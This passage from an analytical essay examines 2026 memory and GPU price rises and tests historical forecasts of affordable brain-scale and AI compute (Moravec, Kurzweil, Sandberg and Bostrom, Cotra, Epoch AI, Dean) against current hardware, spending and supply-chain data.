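The estimates also end before the largest price increases. HBM makers sell under annual contracts, so they could not raise prices during 2026 as fast as makers of ordinary DRAM did. Wccftech's *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms* (2026) reports TrendForce's finding that HBM had become less profitable than some server memory, which gives the makers more leverage in negotiating 2027 contracts. TrendForce expects HBM4, the newest generation, to sell for $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). That is $24 to $44 per gigabyte, two to four times the retail price of DDR5 in August.

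How much of this reaches the buyer depends on the seller's margin. HBM makes up about $2,900 of the B200's $6,400 production cost, so if HBM doubled in price, production would cost 45% more. Nvidia could keep the same dollar profit by raising the chip's $32,000 price 9%, but it would have to raise the price 45% to keep its 80% margin.

Outsiders can't easily see which of these Nvidia is doing. Its most powerful consumer card, the RTX 5090, regularly sells for nearly $5,000, up from an earlier retail price of $2,000. Gamers and small laboratories pay that price, but it is weak evidence of what a cloud company pays for a B300.

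Rental prices are easier to find. An H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in completed deals in mid-October. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives late-November prices of $9.52 an hour for a B200 and $10.85 for a B300. H100 rental prices also rose that week, even though the chip went on sale in 2022.

At these rents, newer chips provide less 16-bit arithmetic per dollar. At peak speed, a dollar of rent buys about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations on an H100 and 0.85 × 10¹⁸ on a B200. For buyers, however, the B200 provides almost twice as much speed per dollar as the H100. The rental figures may come from indices constructed differently, but the B200 still provides fewer operations per dollar of rent even at the H100's advertised rate of $3.53. Customers are probably paying for the B200's larger memory, its speed with shorter numbers, and access to scarce new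 chips. The B200's rent reflects scarcity far more than the cost of the hardware. Rented continuously at $9.52, a B200 would earn back its purchase price in under five months, before running costs, compared with about 13 months for an H100.

### Spending that raises its own prices

Multiplying a budget by price-performance to forecast AI compute assumes the budget doesn't affect price-performance. That was a fair assumption while AI took a small share of the world's chips. AI developers now buy so much memory that their spending raises its price.

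The effect depends on how strongly supply responds. Suppose a 1% higher price brings out s% more hardware. Since the budget B equals price times quantity, the quantity bought grows as

B^(s/(1+s))

If supply can't respond, s is zero, and doubling the budget doubles the price and buys no more hardware. If s is 0.5, a doubled budget buys 26% more hardware at a 59% higher price. If s is 2, perhaps after new factories have opened, it buys 59% more at a 26% higher price. How much hardware a given budget buys therefore depends on how much warning manufacturers had.

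TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) suggests that supply is responding weakly. It estimates that DRAM and NAND will take 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while total capital spending grows by half. Memory spending would then more than double in 2027, and spending on everything else, including buildings, power equipment and logic chips, would fall by about 9%. Investors who see a record budget could expect it to buy far more computing capacity than it does.

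The companies' own figures suggest a smaller effect so far. Epoch AI reports that Microsoft's $190 billion capital spending outlook for fiscal 2026 included about $25 billion, or 13%, for higher component prices. Meta raised its 2026 capital spending range by $10 billion for the same reason. TrendForce's 68% is for a year that has not yet begun and would require a much larger effect.

Price series can also overstate technological progress. If AI spending slowed just as new factories opened, memory would become much cheaper, and a rate fitted to those prices would show rapid progress in price-performance that had little to do with better technology.

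### A memory cycle or a lasting change

Many analysts see the shortage as an unusually large version of a familiar cycle. For 60 years, according to Fortune (2026), memory companies have raced to add capacity when prices were high, and prices have then crashed. *Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026) calls this a once-in-four-decades shortage, but also places it in a history of booms and busts.

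Forecasts for the next two years fit that pattern fairly well. TrendForce expects quarterly DRAM price rises to shrink to between 0 and 5% by the second half of 2027 and prices to fall in 2028, according to *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* (Morales, 2026). NAND prices may start falling sooner, since DRAMeXchange reports that new capacity and weak consumer demand should loosen supply in the second half of 2027. Kyung-Hyeon Kye, a former head of Samsung's chip business, expects Chinese factories to ease the DRAM shortage by late 2027. *Chinese DRAM Expansion Could Lower Memory Prices by 2027* (Outlook Respawn, 2026) adds that a slowdown in AI spending could bring a glut by 2028.

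Others think the market has changed. TechInsights' *Why the AI Memory Shortage Could Keep DRAM and NAND Prices High* argues that AI data centre operators care more about getting memory at all than about its price, so high prices no longer curb demand. Suppliers are also holding back on expansion. Samsung and SK Hynix, which have about 70% of the DRAM market, signalled caution about expanding in late 2025, according to TrendForce's *Memory Price Rally May Run Past 2028* (2025). IDC (2026) likewise describes deliberate restraint and expects the imbalance to outlast 2027 in key segments. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reported in October that industry sources expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30 to 50% for two or three quarters. TechSpot reports that SK Hynix's chief executive told the industry to expect its worst year in 2027 and demand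 above supply beyond 2030, though his company benefits when customers hurry to sign contracts.

High prices may not deter AI companies, but they deter almost everyone else, so the claim that they no longer curb demand is too strong. An analyst at the investment bank Jefferies forecast a 31% fall in smartphone shipments over twelve months, and Digitec's customers bought smaller memory kits. Once other buyers have cut back, total demand can stay above supply only if AI spending keeps growing.

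Long-term contracts are better evidence of a lasting change, but they mainly slow price movements. *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026) reports that the price of some server memory rose less than the market average because contracts kept it within an agreed band. The same bands could delay a fall. But contracts can't keep prices far above production cost for a decade if a competitor is willing to build more factories, and Chinese companies are building them.

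Scarcity will therefore probably continue through most of 2027, and prices will probably fall substantially some time after that. Even if they return to their earlier rate of decline, the recovery could be slow. If DRAM prices stopped rising and then fell 15% a year, the pace AI Impacts found after 2010, undoing a fivefold rise would take ten years. At 36% a year, the rate in the longer record, it would take less than four. A quicker recovery would require a glut like those that ended earlier memory booms.

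## Forecasting when a given amount of computation becomes affordable

Forecasters can turn a price trend around and ask when a given amount of computation will fit a given budget. AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* says that people often use the trend in this way to estimate when the hardware for an AI mind might become cheap. The argument has three premises:

- A task needs a certain amount of computation, R.
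- Someone will pay a certain sum, B, for the hardware.
- Price-performance, now p, will keep growing tenfold every D years.

Today the budget buys hardware that performs B × p operations per second. After t years it buys B × p × 10^(t/D). Setting this equal to R and solving for t gives

waiting time = D × log₁₀(R / (B × p))

The wait is the tenfold time multiplied by the number of factors of ten between what the task requires and what the budget buys now. A 1,000-fold gap is three factors of ten. For that gap, the tenfold times that Sandberg and Bostrom found for processors, together with the 12 years that Grace (2017) reported for the 2010s, give these waits:

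| Tenfold time | Wait for a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|
| 3.5 years | about 10 years |
| 5.6 years | 17 years |
| 8.7 years | 26 years |
| 12 years | 36 years |

Multiplying the budget by ten, or dividing the required computation by ten, brings the date forward by the time price-performance takes to improve tenfold. The forecast covers only when the hardware becomes affordable, not whether anyone will know how to program it.

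### Moravec's thousand-dollar brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the computation needed to match the brain by scaling up from the retina, nerve tissue whose function is fairly well understood. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS). The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

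Moravec set the budget at about $1,000, reasoning that a humanlike machine makes economic sense only if it costs less than a human. He wrote that computer capacity doubled every two years after World War II, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s, and concluded that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

That date was more cautious than the trend he described. By 1998, individual AI programs had about 500 MIPS, probably on machines that cost somewhat more than $1,000. Doubling every year would have closed the remaining 200,000-fold gap by about 2016, and doubling every 18 months would have closed it by about 2024. Closing it by 2030 required doubling only every 22 months.

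Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recounts how all three premises had changed over his career:

| Estimate made in | Operations per second | Budget | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | a few billion dollars | in about ten years |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | $10,000 | about 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 | about 2030 |

Between the last two estimates, Moravec multiplied the requirement by ten, because he now scaled up from the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons, and divided the budget by ten. If the computation a dollar buys grows tenfold every five years, these changes would have delayed the date by ten years. The date hardly moved, because new data showed computing costs falling faster than before. Its stability doesn't confirm the earlier forecast, since the revisions happened to cancel out.

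### Kurzweil's accelerating curve

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) set a higher requirement. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much in about 2023.

Kurzweil also assumed that the tenfold time would keep getting shorter. In his data, speed per dollar had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century and was doubling every year by 2001. His formula for calculations per second per $1,000 is

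10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

It implies that price-performance would take about 4.0 years to grow tenfold at the 2001 rate and 2.9 years at the 2026 rate. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019, but thought another technology, probably three-dimensional circuits, would take over and keep growth accelerating. He also assumed that the arithmetic of neural networks would cost at most a hundredth as much as ordinary computation, which he equated to about six years of progress.

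Kurzweil later forecast slower progress. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he predicted in his 2005 book that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s, whereas the 2001 formula gives 2026. He also calls hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and argues that brain research will supply the software in time.

### Two curves for brain emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom asked when someone could afford to simulate a human brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. Because nobody knew how much detail that would take, they gave separate dates for different levels. At the "spiking neural network" level, the simulation tracks when neurons fire and how strongly they are connected. At the "electrophysiology" level, it divides the neurons into 10¹⁵ small compartments, each with ten electrical or chemical variables. The "metabolome" level adds about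 100 chemicals per compartment.

A simulation needs enough memory to hold all these variables and enough processing speed to update them in real time. At the electrophysiology level, storing one byte per variable takes 10,000 TB. Updating each compartment 10,000 times a second, with 1,000 operations per update, takes 10²² FLOP/s. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when these requirements would be met using one trend curve for memory and two for processing, one for supercomputers and one for commodity computers (ordinary machines on general sale). A tenfold improvement took 4.8 years for memory, 3.7 years for supercomputers and 6.4 years for commodity computers.

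| Level of detail | Memory needed | Affordable | Speed needed | Affordable (supercomputer curve) | Affordable (commodity curve) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | 8,000 TB | 2019 | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrophysiology | 10,000 TB | 2019 | 10²² FLOP/s | 2033 | 2068 |
| Metabolome | 1 million TB | 2029 | 10²⁵ FLOP/s | 2044 | 2087 |

The simulation can run only when both memory and computation are affordable, so its date is the later of the two. At the electrophysiology level, computation becomes affordable 14 years after memory on the supercomputer curve and 49 years after it on the commodity curve. Using the memory dates alone would put a metabolome-level emulation in 2029, at least 15 years too early by the roadmap's figures.

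Sandberg and Bostrom give all these dates for a budget of $1 million, but the supercomputer dates don't match that budget. They start from Roadrunner, which reached about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2008 and cost around $100 million. By the roadmap's formula, $1 million would buy 10²² FLOP/s in 2041, not 2033. The roadmap concludes that human brain emulation should be possible before mid-century if electrophysiology is detailed enough. The supercomputer curve still supports that conclusion with the corrected date, but the commodity curve doesn't.

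### Cotra's training run

Moravec, Kurzweil, and Sandberg and Bostrom all asked when someone could afford to run a mind. In her 2020 "biological anchors" report, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, instead estimated the total FLOP needed to train a transformative AI, one that would greatly speed up economic growth. She based this estimate on several comparisons with biology, such as the computation a human brain performs, and combined them into a probability distribution. She then projected hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress to estimate when someone could afford the training.

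Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's figures with those of superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) who took part in a 2022 tournament. About 30 of them answered each relevant question.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10¹⁷ for 2025, raised in 2022 to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 7 × 10¹⁷ for 2024 |
| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
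| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 |
| Time for that spending to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |

Here FLOP per dollar is the total number of operations a dollar pays for, so it depends on how long the hardware runs and how well the software uses it. In 2022, Cotra corrected her 2020 estimate in three ways. She had based it on Nvidia's V100, but the newer A100 was two to three times as powerful. Large companies paid a third to a half of the rental prices she had used. She had also assumed that training would achieve a third of peak speed, but developers were by then reaching about half. Together, these corrections raise the estimate by a factor of 6 to 13.5, consistent with her actual increase by a factor of 9.5.

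Cotra's median date for transformative AI was 2050 in the original report and 2040 after the 2022 update. With the superforecasters' inputs, her model gives a median of about 2090. The largest part of the difference comes from how fast spending grows, and most of the rest from how fast prices fall. The 2090 median is not the superforecasters' own forecast, since they put only a 3.75% chance on transformative AI by 2070.

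### The hardware assumptions in 2026

Nvidia's B200 offers about 70 billion 16-bit FLOP/s per dollar at peak speed. The table compares that with what the earlier forecasts imply for 2026, or for 2030 in Moravec's case.

| Forecast | Operations per second per dollar | B200 compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, commodity curve | 2.3 billion | 30 times higher |
| Moravec, for 2030 | 100 billion | 30% lower |
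| Sandberg and Bostrom, supercomputer curve | 750 billion | 11 times lower |
| Kurzweil, 2001 formula | 110 trillion | about 1,600 times lower |

Adjusting for inflation since each forecast would raise the B200's figure by a factor of 1.5 to 2, enough to put it ahead of Moravec's target. Consumer GPUs had come within a factor of three of that target by 2017, even with 32-bit numbers. However, Moravec's target was for a general-purpose computer. He rated the chess machine Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS when its special chips were evaluating moves, but at only about 1,000 MIPS for anything else. A GPU is more flexible than a chess chip, but it reaches its peak speed only on highly parallel arithmetic, so his forecast has come true only for tasks that suit GPUs.

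The same caution applies to Sandberg and Bostrom's commodity curve. It is based on Linpack, which normally uses 64-bit numbers, and at 64 bits AI chips would lose most or all of their lead over the curve. Sandberg and Bostrom did anticipate the effect of GPUs. A footnote in their roadmap mentions a debate over whether GPUs already cost only about $0.20 per billion FLOP/s, roughly 2,000 times less than the commodity computers in the forecast. At the commodity curve's rate of improvement, starting from that lower price would make the forecast dates 21 years earlier.

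Kurzweil's curve failed even with his allowance for simpler neural-network arithmetic. Today's 4-bit formats are a fair equivalent of that arithmetic, and with them Nvidia's B300 performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per $1,000, almost 60 times less than he expected by about 2023. Computerwoche also lists a prediction that a $1,000 computer would be 1,000 times as powerful as a human brain by 2030. Even if a brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second, four years of growth at 49% a year would leave $1,000 of hardware thousands of times short of that target.

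The main reason is the assumption of acceleration. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* fits a similar curve, which implies a doubling time of 0.93 years at the time of writing, whereas recent studies had measured more than two years. The paper suggests that these studies cover only one technology, whose growth is naturally levelling off before another takes over. That may be right about the long run, but Kurzweil's dates required the next technology to be on sale by now.

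Memory fell much further behind the forecasts. Moravec estimated that matching the brain would also take 100 million megabytes (100 TB) of memory, and he expected memory and speed to grow together. At August 2026 retail prices of about $12 per gigabyte, that much DRAM costs $1.2 million instead of $1,000. Sandberg and Bostrom projected that 10,000 TB would cost $1 million in 2019, but it costs $120 million at the same 2026 prices. The shortage explains only part of the miss, since 10,000 TB would have cost about $37 million at the regular price of a DDR5 kit in mid-2025.

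Memory can now cost more than processors. For a spiking neural network, the processors would cost about $14 million at the B200's 16-bit peak speed, and the memory about $96 million. At the electrophysiology level, processors are still the larger cost, at about $140 billion. Reducing that to $1 million would take 30 years if price-performance grows 49% a year, and 62 years if it grows tenfold every 12 years.

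Cotra's price assumptions have done better, but the result depends on whether the developer owns or rents its chips. A B200 bought for $32,000 and run for four years at half its peak speed delivers about 4.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, before the cost of servers, networking and electricity, which is close to her 2022 figure for 2025. Renting an H100 at $2.74 an hour gives 6.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, about a sixth of her figure. Her halving time of 2.5 years matches the trend for GPUs released from 2006 to 2021, and is slower than Epoch AI's 1.7 years for 2023 to 2025. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* called this rate too optimistic for the next 50 years. The record so far doesn't support that criticism, though most of those years are still to come.

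### How uncertain the requirement is

Hardware can meet a target that was set too low, and estimates of how much computation the brain performs differ far more than estimates of how fast price-performance improves. A list in Sandberg and Bostrom's appendix runs from 10¹² operations per second, the low end of an estimate scaled up from the retina, to 10²⁸, for a theory that the brain computes with microtubules, tiny structures inside its cells. If the computation a dollar buys grows tenfold every 5.8 years, going from the lowest estimate to the highest at the same price would take more than 90 years.

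Kurzweil argued in advance that even errors of several orders of magnitude would shift his dates by relatively few years. This is true if growth is as fast as he assumed, because each factor of ten then shifts the dates by about three years. If tenfold growth takes 12 years, the shift is 12 years per factor of ten. His argument therefore depends on his assumed growth rate, which is the most doubtful part of his forecast.

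Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, accounted for uncertainty by simulating 100,000 scenarios with randomly drawn assumptions. The computing requirement was centred on the electrophysiology level, and the budget ranged from $1 million to $1 billion. Hardware followed curves that were fitted to past data and eventually level off. The model also included progress in brain scanning and neuroscience. In scenarios where emulation succeeded, the median date was 2064, and half the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of scenarios.

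Exponential growth in price-performance eventually meets any requirement, but growth that levels off may never do so. In 20% of Sandberg's scenarios, computation never became cheap enough. When he replaced Koh and Magee's hardware data with Nordhaus's, that share rose to 51%. The median date moved only from 2064 to 2059, so reporting the median alone would leave out most of the effect of changing the data.

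Uncertainty about how much computation AI would require may have affected Cotra's forecast less than critics expected. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that her highest and lowest anchors roughly cancelled out, so using only the most plausible one would hardly have changed the result. However, that anchor could itself be wrong.

AI may also be limited by knowledge rather than computation. The economist Robin Hanson raised this with Moravec in 1998, noting that many AI researchers thought their fields were limited by how much their programs knew. Moravec answered that intelligence needs both trillions of operations per second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. If so, the date when hardware becomes affordable is only the earliest date at which machine intelligence could arrive.

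### Budgets that change

The formula assumes a fixed budget, but budgets have sometimes changed more than prices. Moravec estimates that computers became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS. Researchers used almost all the gain in price-performance to move from machines costing millions of dollars to workstations and personal computers costing thousands.

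Hanson asked whether this argument meant the field should give all its computers to a few researchers. Moravec replied that giving the equipment of 99% of AI sites to the remaining 1% would provide those sites with 100 times the power, an advantage of about seven years, but that the political fallout would probably cut funding by 90%. If price-performance doubles every year, such a cut would erase more than three of the seven years.

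Sandberg and Bostrom allowed for one large project. Raising the budget from $1 million to $1 billion brings forward their dates for affordable processing power by 11 years on the supercomputer curve and 19 years on the commodity curve. This is how long price-performance takes to improve a thousandfold on each curve, so a bigger budget saves more time when hardware improves more slowly.

Cotra also assumed that spending would grow every year. If spending doubles and prices halve every 2.5 years, the largest affordable training run doubles every 1.25 years, so the wait for a given amount of computation is half as long as with a fixed budget. She was right that developers would pay far more than Moravec had thought reasonable. He doubted that anyone would devote a $20 million computer to producing one artificial human when "inexpensive original-model humans" were available. But one trained system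 can serve millions of users, which makes a much larger budget worthwhile.

### Better algorithms

Better algorithms reduce the requirement while hardware improves. Growth in separate factors combines by adding their orders of magnitude per year, so if algorithms take A years to reduce the requirement tenfold,

waiting time = log₁₀(R / (B × p)) / (1/D + 1/A)

Astral Codex Ten concludes that Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress ruined her forecast. She assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%, meaning that efficiency tripled annually. Her estimate relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, and she said she had spent less time on this input than on any other. When John Crox put newer estimates of the inputs into a successor to Cotra's model, its median date moved from 2043 to 2030.

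If a computation requires 1,000 times more compute than is affordable today, and hardware price-performance grows 49% a year, the wait is 17 years without algorithmic progress. Adding Cotra's 30% annual algorithmic progress shortens the wait to about 10 years, and a yearly tripling of algorithmic efficiency shortens it to 4.6. With yearly tripling, the hardware rate matters much less. If price-performance takes 12 years instead of 5.8 to improve tenfold, the date is delayed by only about nine months, compared with 19 years without algorithmic progress.

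However, algorithmic progress is harder to measure than hardware prices. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates for language models, with halving times of six to eight months, and argues that their agreement is misleading because they measure different things. Epoch AI estimates the computation needed to train a model to a given standard, while Gundlach and colleagues' threefold yearly gain is a fall in the price of running one. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues for a much faster rate, but critics of its method object that the results vary widely with choices that shouldn't matter much. Extending any of these rates for decades would repeat what Hayes did with disks, using less data.

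### Peak speed and useful speed

If a task achieves only a constant fraction u of peak speed, it becomes affordable later by D × log₁₀(1/u), where D is the tenfold time. At 20% of peak, the delay is about four years if D is 5.8 years, and more than eight if D is 12. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty in how much computation the task requires, but it grows if the machine doesn't suit the task.

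In 1992 Moravec tried about six ways of running a robot-mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors. The processors spent so much time exchanging data that he never got more than about 40 MIPS of useful work out of the machine, the equivalent of two of the 20-MIPS workstations on his desk.

Because memory access improves so slowly, Sandberg and Bostrom suggested running brain emulations on many processors, each with its own memory, instead of a few very powerful ones, though the processors would still have to communicate.

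For a task limited by memory bandwidth, the forecaster has to use the trend in bandwidth per dollar instead of the processor curve. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that bandwidth per dollar grew 8% a year. At that rate, a 1,000-fold gain takes 90 years, compared with 17 years for Epoch AI's measure of peak speed.

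## Forecasting the total supply of AI compute

The date when a computation becomes affordable depends on one buyer's budget. The total supply of AI compute depends on everyone's budget at once, and on whether factories and power grids can deliver what those budgets order. Two identities connect the quantities:

capacity bought in a period = spending × price-performance

capacity in use = all past purchases − retired chips − chips not yet running

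The quarterly table behind Epoch AI's 49% growth rate also lists spending. Buyers spent $3.8 billion on AI chips in the first quarter of 2023 and $60.1 billion in the last quarter of 2025 (both in 2025 dollars), about 16 times as much. Price-performance rose about 2.5-fold, so the capacity they bought per quarter rose about 40-fold. On a logarithmic scale, spending's share of the growth is

ln 16 / ln 40 ≈ 0.75

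The split varied a lot from year to year, as the yearly totals from the same table show.

| Year | Spending on AI chips | Growth in spending | Growth in price-performance | Growth in capacity bought | Spending's share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $39 billion | | | | |
| 2024 | $120 billion | 3.1-fold | 1.2-fold | 3.8-fold | 85% |
| 2025 | $196 billion | 1.6-fold | 1.9-fold | 3.1-fold | 43% |

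Buyers got more capacity in 2024 mainly by spending more, but in 2025 the switch to Blackwell chips contributed more than the extra spending did. A forecaster who had seen only the 2024 figures might have left out price-performance and so missed more than half of the growth in 2025.

Forecasters usually count capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would have the same combined peak speed. The purchases in the table add up to about 22 million H100e over the three years, while Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million. The totals differ because the table uses the 4-bit speed of Nvidia's GB300, whereas Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind these estimates, uses 8-bit speeds to compare chips. Using the GB300's 8-bit speed lowers the table's total to about 20 million and the capacity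 bought in 2025 to 13.6 million, 2.7 times as much as in 2024.

### Chips sold and chips running

If chips start running one quarter after they are sold, about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. With a two-quarter delay, about 12 million were. Such short delays matter because sales are growing quickly. If the total sold triples every year, a delay of L years means that 3^(−L) of that total is running, which is 76% for one quarter and 58% for two.

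The true delay between sale and installation is uncertain. CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. But chip makers may record a sale before the cloud company receives the chips. The sales figures are also estimates, and for most chips the 90% confidence interval spans about a factor of two.

Chip retirements matter much less when growth is fast. Epoch AI, which doesn't subtract retired chips, estimates that the combined computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. At that rate, chips sold more than four years ago make up less than 4% of the total (2.3^(−4)). If growth slowed to 25% a year for long enough, chips that old would make up 41%, and a forecast would depend heavily on how long they last.

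### Multiplying budgets by a price trend

A budget-based forecast applies the first identity to the future. In May 2026 Epoch AI noted that capital spending by the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, was growing about 70% a year, and that their plans implied similar growth for 2026. It assumed that chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, in line with the longer historical trend, and concluded that computing capacity would grow two- to threefold in a year. Multiplying these two rates alone gives 1.70 × 1.30 ≈ 2.2, near the bottom of that range. If price-performance instead grows 49% a year, the product is about 2.5.

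The outcome so far is well inside the range. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, and its *Data Insights* reports that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Growth was faster in 2023, at about sixfold a year. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown isn't statistically significant and could be a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips.

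Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, extends several trends to 2030. It projects that total installed capacity will grow 2.3-fold a year and the cost of the largest AI clusters 1.9-fold a year. By 2030, a leading cluster would cost about $200 billion, the largest training runs would need about 10 gigawatts (GW), and Nvidia's chips alone would provide 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP/s, equal to about 260 million H100s at 16 bits. Growth has so far been faster than the report assumed, with the total compute sold roughly tripling in 2025.

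Both forecasts assume that large orders don't affect prices. Epoch AI's price series can't be used to test this assumption because it has only one price for most chips, but rental prices give some evidence against it. The price of a GPU-hour rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI thinks the most likely cause is the amount of compute that Anthropic and OpenAI were buying.

### Counting what factories can make

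Other forecasters start from the supply chain. Dean (2025) did this in *Compute Forecast* for AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. He expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027, or about 2.25-fold a year. This growth would come from both better chips and more of them. Each year, chips would do 1.35 times as much computation per unit of silicon area, and factories would produce 1.65 times as much chip area.

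The second figure comes from the two inputs that Dean considered scarcest, HBM and the advanced packaging that joins it to the logic chips. He expected the capacity for each to double every year, then divided that growth by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to package and taller memory stacks are harder to make. He expected logic wafers to become a limit only after 2027, when they would slow the growth in chip production to about 1.25-fold a year.

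| | Dean | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Total by the end of 2024 | 8.5 million H100e | about 6.5 million |
| Added in 2025 | 11 million H100e | 13.6 million |
| Total by the end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | about 20 million |
| Power for AI data centres, 2025 | 15 GW | about 30 GW |

Dean's forecast of the total for 2025 was only 10% too low because two errors partly cancelled. He overestimated the starting stock but underestimated its growth, expecting it to grow 2.1-fold when it grew about threefold. For 2026, he forecasts 25 million new H100 equivalents (H100e). If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, they will reach about 34 million H100e that year.

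The 30 GW figure comes from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, written for a scenario about Europe's position in AI. Dividing it by 20 million H100e gives 1.5 kilowatts per H100e, about twice what Dean assumed, although some of that capacity may not yet have had chips installed.

Europe 2031 extends Dean's work to 2031 and forecasts 370 GW for that year. In this forecast, growth slows from about 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold, mainly because of the limited supply of EUV lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest features of a chip. The forecast assumes that the world will have about 700 of these machines by 2031. If they made only AI chips from 2026 onwards, they could supply 780 to 870 GW, so reaching 370 GW requires a little less than half of their output.

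Enverus, an energy data company, is far more cautious about that share. It estimates that AI used 20 to 25% of EUV capacity in 2025 and will use about 30% by 2030. Its central forecast is 25 GW of new AI chips in 2030, with a range of 18 to 35 GW, while Europe 2031's path needs about 60 GW of new capacity in an average year. The two figures are closer than they look, because Enverus probably counts only the chips' power. Its figure for 2023 is 1.2 GW, close to the total of about 1.1 GW from Epoch AI's chip-by-chip estimates for that year, which use the chips' rated power. A data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, so 25 GW of chips would need about 50 GW of data centres.

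Chinese factories have made little difference to these totals so far. In early 2024 Huawei was shipping about 112,500 AI chips a quarter, by Epoch AI's rough estimate, which amounted to 45,000 H100e, or 5% of the quarter's total. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that about 10% of all AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there. It also puts Huawei's Horinger data centre at 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, which works out at about 105,000 H100e. Europe 2031 gives China 11% of the world's AI compute measured by power but only about 5% in H100e, because Chinese chips use more electricity for the same computation. If extra Chinese production doubled that 5%, world supply would reach a given level about three weeks sooner at the current pace of growth, though the extra chips would matter far more to Chinese developers who can't buy American ones.

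### Packaging, memory and storage

Forecasters have had trouble predicting which input would run short first. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* expected power to be the first limit on the largest training runs, followed by chip manufacturing. It estimated that 100 million H100e could be available for training by 2030 (range: 20 million to 400 million). But Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC expanded its packaging capacity from about 37,500 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to about 70,000 a year later, close to the doubling that Dean assumed. HBM then became the bottleneck, and Epoch AI reports that the shortage should last through 2027.

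Buyers can relieve a shortage quickly only if they can outbid someone else. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest American designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's HBM and advanced packaging, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. They could in principle have got eight times as much logic by outbidding phone and computer makers, but they had to wait for new production lines to get more packaging and HBM. As AI grows, other buyers will have a smaller share of logic capacity left to bid for. If AI's use doubled twice from 12%, it would take 48% of the 2025 capacity by 2027, and Nvidia's Rubin chips are moving to TSMC's 3-nanometre lines, where other customers also want space.

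HBM could limit supply even if processors keep improving. An Nvidia B300 has 288 GB of HBM and does 8-bit arithmetic about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so it has about 127 GB per H100e. The H200, which is as fast as the H100, has 141 GB. Memory per unit of computation therefore fell only about 10% from the H200 to the B300. If it falls 10% each year, HBM production in gigabytes has to grow about 2.3-fold a year for compute to grow 2.5-fold. Makers can divert more DRAM lines to HBM, but that would worsen the shortage of ordinary memory.

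Designers may also get more from the memory they have. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running AI agents, measured by an index that accounts for memory and the links between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. A forecast in H100e would have underestimated the growth in this capacity.

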